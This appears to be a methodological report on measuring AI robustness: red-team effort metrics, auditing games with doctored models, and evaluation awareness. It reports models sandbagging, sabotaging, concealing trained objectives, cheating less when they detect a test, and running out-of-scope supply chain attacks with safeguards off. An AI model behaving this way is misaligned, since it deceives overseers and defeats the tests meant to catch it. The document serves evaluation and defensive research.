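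To predict failures that a test is too small to reveal, researchers need more than a pass or fail for each prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each prompt produces a harmful reply, even if the prompt has never produced one. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts rises as the set grows, with the magnitude of its logarithm shrinking by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts is multiplied by ten.

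Suppose, for illustration, that the most dangerous of 100 prompts works once in 100 million tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The number of zeros in the tries needed has halved, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts will work once in 100 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 once in ten. A test of 1,000 prompts can therefore provide evidence of a serious failure among 100,000, even if the test finds no failures. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

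When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But across a wider range of test sizes and models, the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the risk. Most of the experiments measured only the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. They also assumed that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

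Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful reply, not just one specific sentence. They alter the model internally so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample its replies, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the estimated probability is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities this small from about 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights, which the bank does not have for a rented model.

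The same work shows that one harmless reply to a request is weak evidence that a model won't give a harmful one. Angell and colleagues first tested Llama-3.1-8B with one reply to each of 313 harmful requests, with the model choosing the most likely word at every step. It gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of them. When they generated 10,000 varied replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent. An automated judge classified the replies, so false positives may have inflated the second figure.

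*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of severe failures using only the model's replies, so an outside tester could use it. The tester generates random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, and varies them to find still worse ones. Multiplying the share kept at each stage by the final failure rate gives an estimate of the probability of failure under the original random prompts. If the tester keeps the worst tenth twice and a fifth of the final set fails, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. Ordinary automated red teaming also concentrates on prompts that cause failures, but it does not track these shares, so it finds severe failures without showing how probable they are.

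So far, Eshra and colleagues have tested the method only on replies that are far too long or endlessly repetitive. They build their random prompts from another language model's vocabulary, and warn that the results do not estimate how often failures will happen in real use. The estimates also varied substantially depending on which other model they used.

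## Measuring resistance by the effort an attack takes

Counting campaigns ignores how long each one lasted. If the bank's four testers give up after an hour, the number of failed campaigns is the same as if they had worked for a fortnight, but the board has learned much less. An older proposal avoids this problem by describing a system's security by how much effort attackers need to break it.

### Effort in place of time

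Engineers measure a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether security could have a similar measure, and concluded that time is rarely the right variable for deliberate attacks. A system that nobody attacks may run indefinitely without a breach. Offering a bribe takes only a moment, and its chance of success depends on its size. They proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort, which could include money, hours, experience and ability, as well as work done away from the target, such as practising on a different system.

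Suppose, for simplicity, that hours of work are a good enough measure. If E is the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, the security function gives the probability that the system survives an effort of e:

R(e) = P(E > e)

In the simplest model, every hour of attack has the same small chance of success, whatever has happened so far. If attackers achieve λ breaches per hour on average, then

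R(e) = exp(−λe)

and the mean effort to a breach is 1/λ. If a fraudster needs 40 hours on average to obtain another customer's account number, the assistant survives a 40-hour attack only 37 per cent of the time, and one fraudster in ten gets in within about four hours. The claim that a fraudster "would need at least 40 hours" is therefore much stronger than a claim about the average. The bank would do better to state a probability, such as a 90 per cent chance of surviving 40 hours.

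Under this model, the hours spent on a test that found nothing also count as evidence. Suppose 15 testers attack the assistant separately for 40 hours each, a total of 600 hours, and none succeeds. The chance of that result is exp(−600λ), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 0.005. The bank can say with 95 per cent confidence that the mean effort is at least 200 hours, and that a 40-hour attack succeeds at most 18 per cent of the time. Treating the test as 15 failed campaigns gives the same 18 per cent limit.

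Yet 600 people who attacked for one hour each would also give these figures. Littlewood and colleagues noticed that the simple model makes many small attacks equivalent to a few large ones, and doubted whether this was reasonable. Stanford AIMS Lab compares 50 testers who spend an hour each on a wide range of attacks with five experts who spend ten hours each on a single kind. Both teams would report 50 hours, but the first would try more kinds of attack, while the second would develop long attacks that can reveal differences between very robust systems. A test made up of one-hour attempts will never include an attack that takes six hours to build, however many attempts there are.

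The chance of success per hour may also change during an attack. It may fall because attackers try their most promising ideas first, or rise because they learn about the system as they go. Littlewood and colleagues thought these tendencies might cancel out, but left the question to experiment. They also allowed that some systems might survive unlimited effort, in which case the average effort needed for a successful attack would not be finite.

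Even failed attempts can be valuable to an attacker. If a password is one of 1,000 possibilities, an attacker who guesses at random without repeats needs 500.5 guesses on average. After 900 failures, she needs only 50.5 more on average, and she could sell her list of failures to another attacker. Similarly, a tester who runs out of time may have already spent most of the effort needed to break the bank's assistant, but readers couldn't tell this from a report that gives only the result "no breach".

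To settle such questions, Littlewood and colleagues suggested having "tame" attackers attack a real system and recording what they did. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993), Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues described a pilot experiment of this kind, which they believed was the first. The average of four hours that students needed in the experiment mentioned earlier is the same sort of measurement.

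US defence researchers studied a similar quantity called "adversary work factor". Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood wrote a paper on it for a security workshop in September 2000, according to dblp's bibliographic record *NSPW 2000*. Bellevue University's blog post *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?* describes the work as DARPA research and reports Schudel and Wood's hypothesis that work factor is "a quantifiable metric" of a complex system's relative strengths and weaknesses. The post proposes rating software as laboratories rate safes.

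A keynote talk by Sanders shows how a customer could write attack effort into a specification. The system, which passed messages between programs, had to keep all its critical functions running under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team that had spent three months planning. It also had to stop 95 per cent of attacks from reaching their objectives for 12 hours. The specification lists planning time separately from hours of resistance, which many reports of testing hours do not.

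### Safes rated in minutes

Manufacturers of safes have used effort ratings for decades. In the United States, the testing company UL certifies a safe as TL-15 if skilled people with a stated set of tools fail to get through its door in 15 minutes. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, a manufacturer's page, explains that to succeed, two testers must open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. The clock runs only while their tools are working on the safe, so pauses to think or change a drill bit do not count.

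The letters in a rating show which tools the testers used and which part of the safe they attacked. In UL's (2009) classes, TL means tools, TRTL adds cutting torches, and TXTL adds explosives. A suffix of X6 means the testers attacked the body as well as the door. A TL-15 rating doesn't cover a thief who comes through the side of the safe, much as a claim about the bank's chat window doesn't cover a fraudster who bribes a branch employee.

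Attack time alone is a poor measure of resistance. *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), a paper from the European security industry association ESSA, compares two levels in the US standard for cash-machine safes. Both require 15 minutes of resistance, but the testers have different tools, and ESSA considers the second level at least four times as secure as the first. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes a similar difference for gun safes. The second and third levels both involve a ten-minute attack, but at the third level the testers use more advanced tools and only need to make a much smaller hole.

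A burglar would usually take much longer than the rating suggests. ESSA says laboratories are several times faster because their staff test safes regularly, study the drawings and have several tries. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) gives the example of containers for US government secrets, some of which were rated at zero minutes against forced entry, though opening one outside the laboratory could take an hour or more.

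Blaze rejects treating the laboratory's time as a minimum, even though the test conditions favour the attacker, because a better tool or technique could cut the time substantially after the test. He also doubts that the time is much use as a maximum, because a burglar is unlikely to have such good conditions. He regards the ratings mainly as guidelines for comparing safes. New techniques can also make an AI developer's estimate of effort too high, and the estimate probably goes out of date faster than a safe's rating, because a new method of attack can spread online within a day.

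European standards are designed to account for more than time. Under the standard for safes and vaults, each tool has a value for the effort of bringing and using it and a factor for the risk it poses to the burglar. The laboratory combines these with the time taken to calculate a score in resistance units. ESSA thinks this approach is the closest to a real burglary, but admits that the values are subjective and that the testers need a lot of experience.

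At the other extreme, a machine tests security glass by striking a pane with an axe a fixed number of times. Different laboratories usually get the same result, but the machine can't adapt to the material as a skilled burglar does. Replaying a fixed list of jailbreaks is similarly repeatable, but it can't adapt to the model's responses as a skilled attacker does.

### Scoring an attack in points

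The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products, measures effort in points instead of minutes. Its evaluation manual is the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), also published as ISO/IEC 18045. Evaluators estimate an attack's "attack potential" by adding points for the time it takes, the attackers' expertise, their knowledge of the product, their opportunity to attack it and the equipment they need. A higher total means a more demanding attack.

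GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips and devices, compares this general scale with the one for smart cards. The smart-card scale has separate scores for finding an attack and for using it. The table shows low and high values for three of the factors.

| Factor | General scale | Smart cards: finding the attack | Smart cards: using it |
|---|---|---|---|
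| Time | 1 (under a week), 19 (over six months) | 1 (under a day), 6 (over four months) | 3 (under a day), 10 (over four months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman), 8 (multiple experts) | 0 (layman), 7 (multiple experts) | 0 (layman), 6 (multiple experts) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public), 11 (critical) | 0 (public), 9 (beyond critical) | 0 (public), 5 (critical) |

On the general scale, opportunity adds nothing if it is unlimited and 10 points if it is difficult.

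Suppose an attack on the bank's assistant takes several days, which scores 1, and needs experts in both language models and banking software, which adds 8. The attackers use only public information, can log in as often as they like, and work on ordinary computers. None of these factors adds to the score, so the total is 9.

A second attack also takes a few days and unlimited logins, but a layman could carry it out if he knew a closely guarded detail of how the bank's filter works. It scores 1 for time and 11 for critical knowledge, and the total of 12 ranks it as harder than the first. If a former employee publishes the detail, the score drops to 1 overnight. The bank should therefore look at the parts of a score as well as the total, because points for secrecy can be lost much more suddenly than points for expertise.

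The smart-card scale has one advantage for jailbreaks, which is that it scores finding an attack separately from using it. Suppose several experts, using public information, need more than four months to find a way round the assistant's safeguards. Finding it scores 13, with 6 for time and 7 for expertise. A layman can then copy the method in under a day, which scores 3. The full attack scores 16 on these factors, but anybody who reads about the method later needs only the effort that scores 3. GlobalPlatform notes that damage from attacks on connected devices becomes catastrophic if attackers can repeat them on a large scale, and that the schemes hardly consider attacks made up of several parts.

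FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from Sweden's certification scheme, lists the five categories into which evaluators group attacks: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. In one type of evaluation, a product only has to resist attackers with Basic potential, so readers of the certificate at least know which attackers it covers. The evaluators report any remaining weakness that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit, but do not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. FMV explains that evaluators typically won't recognise weaknesses that take very high potential to exploit.

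Evaluators still have to use judgement to assign points. They decide who counts as an expert and, if they haven't carried out an attack, how long it would take. The scheme requires them to record each decision separately, so another evaluator can challenge the 8 points for expertise while accepting the rest.

### What an hour of red teaming contains

AI developers and testing bodies also measure effort in hours, often the hours it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole class of forbidden requests. Anthropic has paid outside testers to look for one in models protected by its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained to screen a model's inputs and outputs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has timed its own testers' search for universal jailbreaks. No standard specifies the testers and tools for this work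 as UL's standards do for safes, so readers have to check who did the testing and what tools they used.

The average can mislead if some testers never succeed. Suppose two of the bank's four testers break the assistant, after 5 and 15 hours, and the other two stop at 40 hours without success. The successful attacks took 10 hours on average, but the team spent 100 hours in total to achieve two breaches, so the simple model gives a mean effort of 50 hours. Leaving out the unsuccessful testers would make the assistant look five times weaker. If all four testers had stopped at 40 hours without success, the team could use their 160 hours of effort only to set a lower limit on the mean, of about 53 hours.

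The measured effort also depends on when timing starts. *Adversary Modeling to Develop Forensic Observables* (2004) breaks down attackers' time, based on several mock attacks. Gathering intelligence and arranging logistics took 40 per cent, detailed preparation 30 per cent, and testing and practice 20 per cent. Exploring the live system and carrying out the attack took only 5 per cent each. At those proportions, an attack that took one hour to carry out needed 20 hours of work in total. *Red Team Metrics* (2008), from the US national laboratory Sandia, likewise separates the cost of discovering an attack from the costs of developing and executing it. A tester who arrives with a library of jailbreaks built up over years may record very little of the effort that went into it.

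Safe-lock ratings specify the attacker's skill because an expert can achieve much more in an hour than a novice. According to Blaze, a "Group 1" combination lock should resist an expert for at least 20 hours, even if the expert knows how to work out the combination from slight movements of the dial. "Group 2" locks, which most commercial safes use, are supposed to be secure only against non-experts. Anyone practised in the technique may be able to open one without leaving a trace. If testers who had never learned the technique rated a Group 2 lock, their rating would apply to most burglars but would not show how long the lock could resist the few who knew it.

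Pay affects who takes part and how long they continue. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the reward determines whether an attacker is willing to make the effort. Suppose an hour's work on the assistant has a 0.5 per cent chance of success and the bank offers $10,000 for a breach. An hour is worth $50 on average, so a professional who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere has little reason to start. A fraudster who expects to steal $500,000 would value the same hour at $2,500. If nobody claims the reward, the assistant may be secure, or the people who could have broken it may have had better-paid work.

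An hour of testing may represent more or less than an hour of a criminal's effort, depending on the access each has. Testers who have read the filter's design, like the laboratory staff with the drawings of the safe, should need less time than an outsider. They may also keep their accounts after sending thousands of suspicious messages, while a real bank would block a customer after a few. But if the bank gives its testers only the chat window, a fraudster who has stolen the design documents may get past the filter faster than they did.

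The effort an attack takes also depends on feedback. The lock experts succeed because they learn something about the mechanism from the dial after every attempt. A tester who can tell whether the model refused her request or a filter blocked the reply can improve the attack much faster than one who sees the same message either way. The report should therefore include what testers saw after each attempt, as well as how many hours they spent.

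Automation almost completely breaks the link between an attack's effort and the human hours it takes. A typical three-number safe lock has at least 51,200 distinct combinations, allowing for the play in the dial. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 427 hours to try them all, which Blaze considers infeasible by hand. A motor attached to the dial can search most such locks overnight or over a weekend. With language models, an attacker can also run many copies of an automated tester at once. Running a hundred copies for an hour provides 100 hours of attack for one hour of the attacker's time, plus the cost of computing. If a report combines human and automated hours into one total, the bank can learn little from it about how much time and money a fraudster would need.

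### Separating the tester from the system

The success rate of attacks and the hours they take both depend on the tester as well as the system. Psychologists face the same problem with exams, because a high mark may mean an able candidate or easy questions. They use item-response models, which estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers.

Stanford AIMS Lab applies such a model to red teaming by treating the AI model as the candidate and each attack as a question. The attack's strength corresponds to the question's difficulty. A similar model can treat the tester as the source of strength. Let s be the tester's strength, r the system's resistance, and p the chance that an attack succeeds. The log-odds of success are then the difference between the two:

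ln[p / (1 − p)] = s − r, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − r)))

If the tester's strength equals the system's resistance, the tester succeeds half the time. Against a system with a resistance of 0, a tester with a strength of +1 succeeds 73 per cent of the time and one with a strength of −1 succeeds 27 per cent. A supplier who hired the second tester would report a far better result for the same system.

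Because the formula uses only the difference between strength and resistance, one tester's result on one system cannot determine either value. A success rate of 73 per cent fits a tester at +1 and a system at 0 as well as it fits a tester at −1 and a system at −2. Adding 5 to every strength and every resistance would not change any prediction. Somebody therefore has to choose the zero point, and the testers have to attack enough of the same systems to put all the results on one scale.

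A reference system can provide the connection. Suppose Ann, who tests for one supplier, attacks assistant X, and Ben, who tests for another, attacks assistant Y. Both also attack the same reference assistant, whose resistance the bank sets at 0.

| Tester | Success on the reference | Tester's strength | Success on the new assistant | New assistant's resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 73% | +1 | 50% (X) | +1 |
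| Ben | 27% | −1 | 27% (Y) | 0 |

The reference shows that Ben is a much weaker tester than Ann and that X is the more resistant assistant. Without it, the bank would prefer Y, because attacks succeeded 27 per cent of the time on Y and 50 per cent of the time on X. If Ann had attacked Y as well, the bank could have reached the right conclusion without a reference, because the model predicts that she would have succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

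This connection adds uncertainty, since each comparison depends on several measured rates. If each of the four rates came from 100 independent attacks, the estimated gap of 1 between X and Y would have a margin of error of about 0.86 at 95 per cent confidence, so the gap would be barely large enough to rank them. When each attack is a whole campaign, 400 of them would cost far more than the bank could afford, so the method suits short attacks with a clear result. The method also can't give a finite resistance to a system that nobody has broken.

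The same idea works for hours. If Ann takes 2 hours to break the reference and 20 to break X, and a slower tester takes 6 and 60, both results suggest that X takes ten times as much effort as the reference. The bank could rely on this ratio more than on either tester's hours. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, a thesis, treats effort as a mixture of attackers' education, skill and experience. It similarly presents its measures as benchmarks for choosing between designs, rather than as full descriptions of how a system behaves under attack.

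All this assumes that one number can describe a tester's strength. Two of the most productive professionals on the university network apparently found none of the same flaws, which suggests that it can't. Ann might be better at persuading a model and Ben at misusing the tools connected to it. If X and Y differ in which of these skills works better against them, Ann's result on the reference is weak evidence of how she would do against Y. Stanford AIMS Lab describes statistical models with more than one dimension, which can represent such differences but need more data.

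Attacks also differ in how well they separate systems. In the full version of the model, each attack has a discrimination value that multiplies the difference between strength and resistance. When that difference is 1, increasing the discrimination value from 1 to 2 raises the stronger side's chance of winning from 73 to 88 per cent. Stanford AIMS Lab proposes a bank of attacks with known strengths and discrimination values, from which testers could draw easy attacks for weak systems and hard ones for strong systems. The bank should also include harmless requests, so that an assistant can't look resistant by refusing everything.

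Reference systems and sets of attacks become less reliable as measures over time. If Ben practises on the reference for a month, he will break it more often without getting better at breaking Y, and the calculation will then overstate Y's resistance. Developers will also train their models against any attack that becomes well known, so it will become weaker against newer models but not against the reference. The bank could keep an old version of its own assistant as a reference, provided it never changes that version and never lets the testers see it before the test.

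## Checking the testers and the test conditions

Comparing testers on a reference assistant won't reveal a kind of flaw that they all miss. To find out what they miss, the bank needs a system with a flaw it already knows about. Its engineers could make a copy of the assistant that gives out other customers' details in one unusual situation, then have the testers examine it without telling them what is wrong. Laboratory scientists call this kind of check a positive control. The testers should also examine a copy with no planted flaw, because a team that reports a problem in every system would otherwise get a perfect score.

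Suppose two testing firms each examine ten doctored assistants, all with different flaws, and ten ordinary ones. Firm A reports flaws in nine of the doctored assistants and eight of the ordinary ones. Firm B reports flaws in six of the doctored assistants and none of the ordinary ones. Firm A catches more of the doctored assistants, but its reports of flaws are weak evidence because it makes them almost as often when nothing is wrong. Its clean reports are also slightly weaker evidence than firm B's. Firm A passes 10 per cent of doctored assistants and 20 per cent of ordinary ones, so the likelihood ratio for a clean report is 0.5. Firm B passes 40 per cent and 100 per cent, for a ratio of 0.4.

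The testers shouldn't know how many of the systems are doctored, and they need the same access and hours as in the real test. Ideally, the bank would mix the controls in with the testers' ordinary jobs, since people who know there is something to find will probably search longer.

### What auditors found in doctored models

Researchers already test how well people and programs find hidden aims in language models, in exercises called auditing games. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores in training by means its developers did not intend, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that examined the model discovered its objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

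That is a small sample. If each team independently has a probability p of finding the objective, the chance that at least three of four succeed is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

Suppose three of four independent teams find a flaw, and each had the same probability p of finding it. The chance that at least three teams find it is 4p³ − 3p⁴, which falls to 2.5 per cent when p is about 0.19. The chance that at least one team misses it is 1 − p⁴, which falls to 2.5 per cent when p is about 0.99. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate therefore runs from about 19 to 99 per cent, which is too wide to show how much a clean report is worth. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 90 per cent, 29 teams in a row would have to find the flaw (0.9²⁹ = 0.047).

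Later experiments used more models, and some included clean ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave a team of auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they performed worse in tests than they could. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic mixed three models trained to sabotage the company's work with two harmless ones. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and had an AI agent investigate them.

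| Experiment | Auditor | Planted flaws found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four teams, same model | 3 of 4 teams | No clean models |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | One team, not allowed to train the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | Same team, allowed to train them | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an automated agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
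| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with ordinary chat access | 35.5% of runs | No clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Same agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% of runs | No clean models |

In phase one of the institute's game, the auditors had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activity. They did worse than chance. The people who prepared the models had trained harmless oddities into some of them, such as double negatives or switching languages while reasoning, and these made clean models look suspicious. The auditors were confident that only one of the five models, Cedar, was fit for release, but Cedar was one of the sandbaggers, and its makers had trained it to imitate a weaker model.

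In phase two the auditors got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, which was the most important access they had lacked. When they trained Cedar on one correct answer to a test question, its scores rose sharply, and they raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. They also cleared one harmless model. But they ran out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises, the only task on which the other sandbagger deliberately underperformed, and they wrongly lowered their estimate for that model from 93 to 49 per cent. Taylor and colleagues think that training on that task would probably have exposed it.

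A report on what a model can't do should say whether the testers were able to train it. In a study by Taylor and colleagues, training on correct examples from the test restored the full performance of every model that was deliberately underperforming. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a jump in scores doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now to remove any underperformance, whether or not they have detected it. They also say that one team and ten models, including those in a practice game, are not enough to establish a detection rate.

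The researcher in Anthropic's game, who does the same job in the company's real audits, classified all five models correctly within two hours. He worked from about 2,100 transcripts produced by an automated agent. A board that received only the agent's own summaries and average scores would have missed two of the three saboteurs, although the agent had usually marked the incriminating transcripts correctly. The evidence got lost among thousands of other transcripts, many showing milder misbehaviour.

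Even with this perfect score, the auditor's true error rates could be high. If the results were independent, three detections out of three would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the detection rate is at least 37 per cent, and no false alarms out of two would show only that the false alarm rate is below 78 per cent. The saboteurs were also easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

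Automated auditors can repeat a test often enough to narrow these ranges. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. The results depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The tools also affected which flaws it found. With transcripts from another auditing program, it identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it identified a bias about animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

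These rates are precise for the models tested, but all the models in the main results came from the same base model, and 896 runs covered only 14 behaviours. Unlike a tester on an ordinary job, the agent also knew that there was something to find and could submit ten guesses, any of which could earn the point.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A high detection rate for planted flaws is less reassuring if flaws that arise during ordinary training are harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internals, whereas flaws from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Treutlein and colleagues similarly suspect that some of their saboteurs admitted their aims only because of how they were trained.

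Planted flaws can also be harder to find. The sandbagging models in the institute's game had learned to underperform directly, so they did not need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might have seen it. Taylor and colleagues expect that a model that reasoned its way to sandbagging could be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) shows that an auditor's success at finding a planted flaw depends heavily on how the flaw was planted. An auditing agent tried to identify the planted bias in 163 models, and did best with biases about race, then gender, then age. The more often a model's written reasoning openly used the bias, the more often the agent found it by conversation alone (a correlation of 0.79). Checks of how well each bias had been planted also predicted the agent's success. Anyone who runs a positive control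 should publish such checks, because without them readers can't tell whether the testers were skilled or the flaw was obvious. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from Anthropic, reports that an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. The score could have been very different with another ten.

The bank can learn more from a failed control than from a passed one. If its testers miss a planted flaw that the engineers thought would be easy to find, their clean report on the real assistant is weak evidence. Testers who find the flaw may still miss subtler ones. Planting several flaws of graded difficulty would show roughly how difficult a flaw they can find.

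The bank could also use a flaw that nobody planted. If it kept the version of the assistant that leaked through joint accounts, it could give that version to testers who have not heard about the leak. This control still checks only for the sort of flaw that somebody has found before. The "clean" copies may also contain other flaws, so somebody has to check each unexpected report before counting it as a false alarm. Sheshadri and colleagues had the same difficulty, because their agent could find problems already present in the base model.

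### Models that detect a test

Even good testers can get a misleading result if the system behaves differently during a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among models from the same company, newer ones did better.

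Models also mention tests without being asked. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of runs on some tests. Anthropic saw this share rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to pursue hidden aims, the models took fewer covert actions in tests but also became more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the tests.

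The newest system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a model, show signs of test awareness still rising. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used readings of the model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test influenced its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge found this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness than for GPT-6 Astra. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers don't know which way to adjust the results.

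Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot or very little. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

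OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models performed in a safety test and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test measured whether a model respected warnings it met during a programming task. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when their reasoning correctly identified this purpose, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when it concluded that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which made the warning itself look like a trick.

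Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that this was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised success substantially and naming a wrong one lowered it. That may explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at the purpose. Hsu and Arnesen's result means that a poor score can be as misleading as a good one, although they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

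Suppose the bank's assistant never leaks when it detects a test, and it detects 80 per cent of the 520 clean prompts. Only the other 104 provide evidence about how it treats real customers. The upper limit on the leak rate rises from 0.57 per cent to about 2.8 per cent, and the bank would not know this from the number of prompts.

A report can reveal the problem by giving the share of transcripts in which the model mentions a test, both in testing and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for the language model Beam and finds that the share differed noticeably from ordinary traffic only in the jailbreak test. It also warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues found that how realistic a transcript seems depends partly on which model wrote it, so the comparison can mislead if the real conversations come from other models.

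Once testers know what gives a test away, they can make it more realistic to reduce the model's awareness of being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's own staff working with a coding assistant to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. Better surroundings won't help if the task is implausible, such as a high-stakes job that nobody yet gives to a model. The bank can at least give its dummy accounts believable names and years of transactions. It will have to repeat the check with each new model, because OpenAI finds that newer models more easily detect invented data and inconsistent replies from their tools. It can also use Hsu and Arnesen's method of running the same test with different stated purposes. If the results change a lot, the measured rate depends on what the model takes the test to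 be.

### Safeguards on or off

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported tests of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated software world. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. These attacks were outside the scope of the exercise, and a few still happened after the institute made the limits explicit.

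The institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block this sort of activity, so the 29.2 per cent figure is evidence about what the model may do if the filters fail, not the rate that a customer would see. The institute names simulation awareness as the main limitation of even this evidence, since the model may have noticed that its surroundings were artificial and acted differently as a result. People who read only a headline may miss these conditions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) explains the filters and the simulation in its text, but not in its title.

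The bank should ask for separate results with the safeguards on and off, because it can't calculate one from the other. If jailbreaks get money-laundering advice from the model 20 per cent of the time with its safeguards off, and a filter stops 95 per cent of such replies in general, multiplying 20 per cent by the 5 per cent that get through gives a success rate of 1 per cent. But an attacker will choose the jailbreaks whose replies the filter misses, so the real rate could be close to 20 per cent.

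Two products can use the same underlying model but have different safeguards, so a test of one doesn't establish how well the other's safeguards work. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share a model, but Mythos has looser restrictions, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

Other conditions can matter as much as the filters, and the institute's next large test shows how to report them. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the target in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute listed conditions that favoured the models: it had disabled their safeguards, no security staff were watching, one Windows protection was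 off, and a routing mistake gave the models a better starting point than intended. It also listed changes that might have made the models stronger, such as a larger budget or a human guide. Readers can then judge whether each condition helped or hindered the models.

### Versions that change after the test

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that when the Zero Energy results came out, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had stricter safeguards. The change may well have reduced the risk, but the institute's test cannot show by how much.

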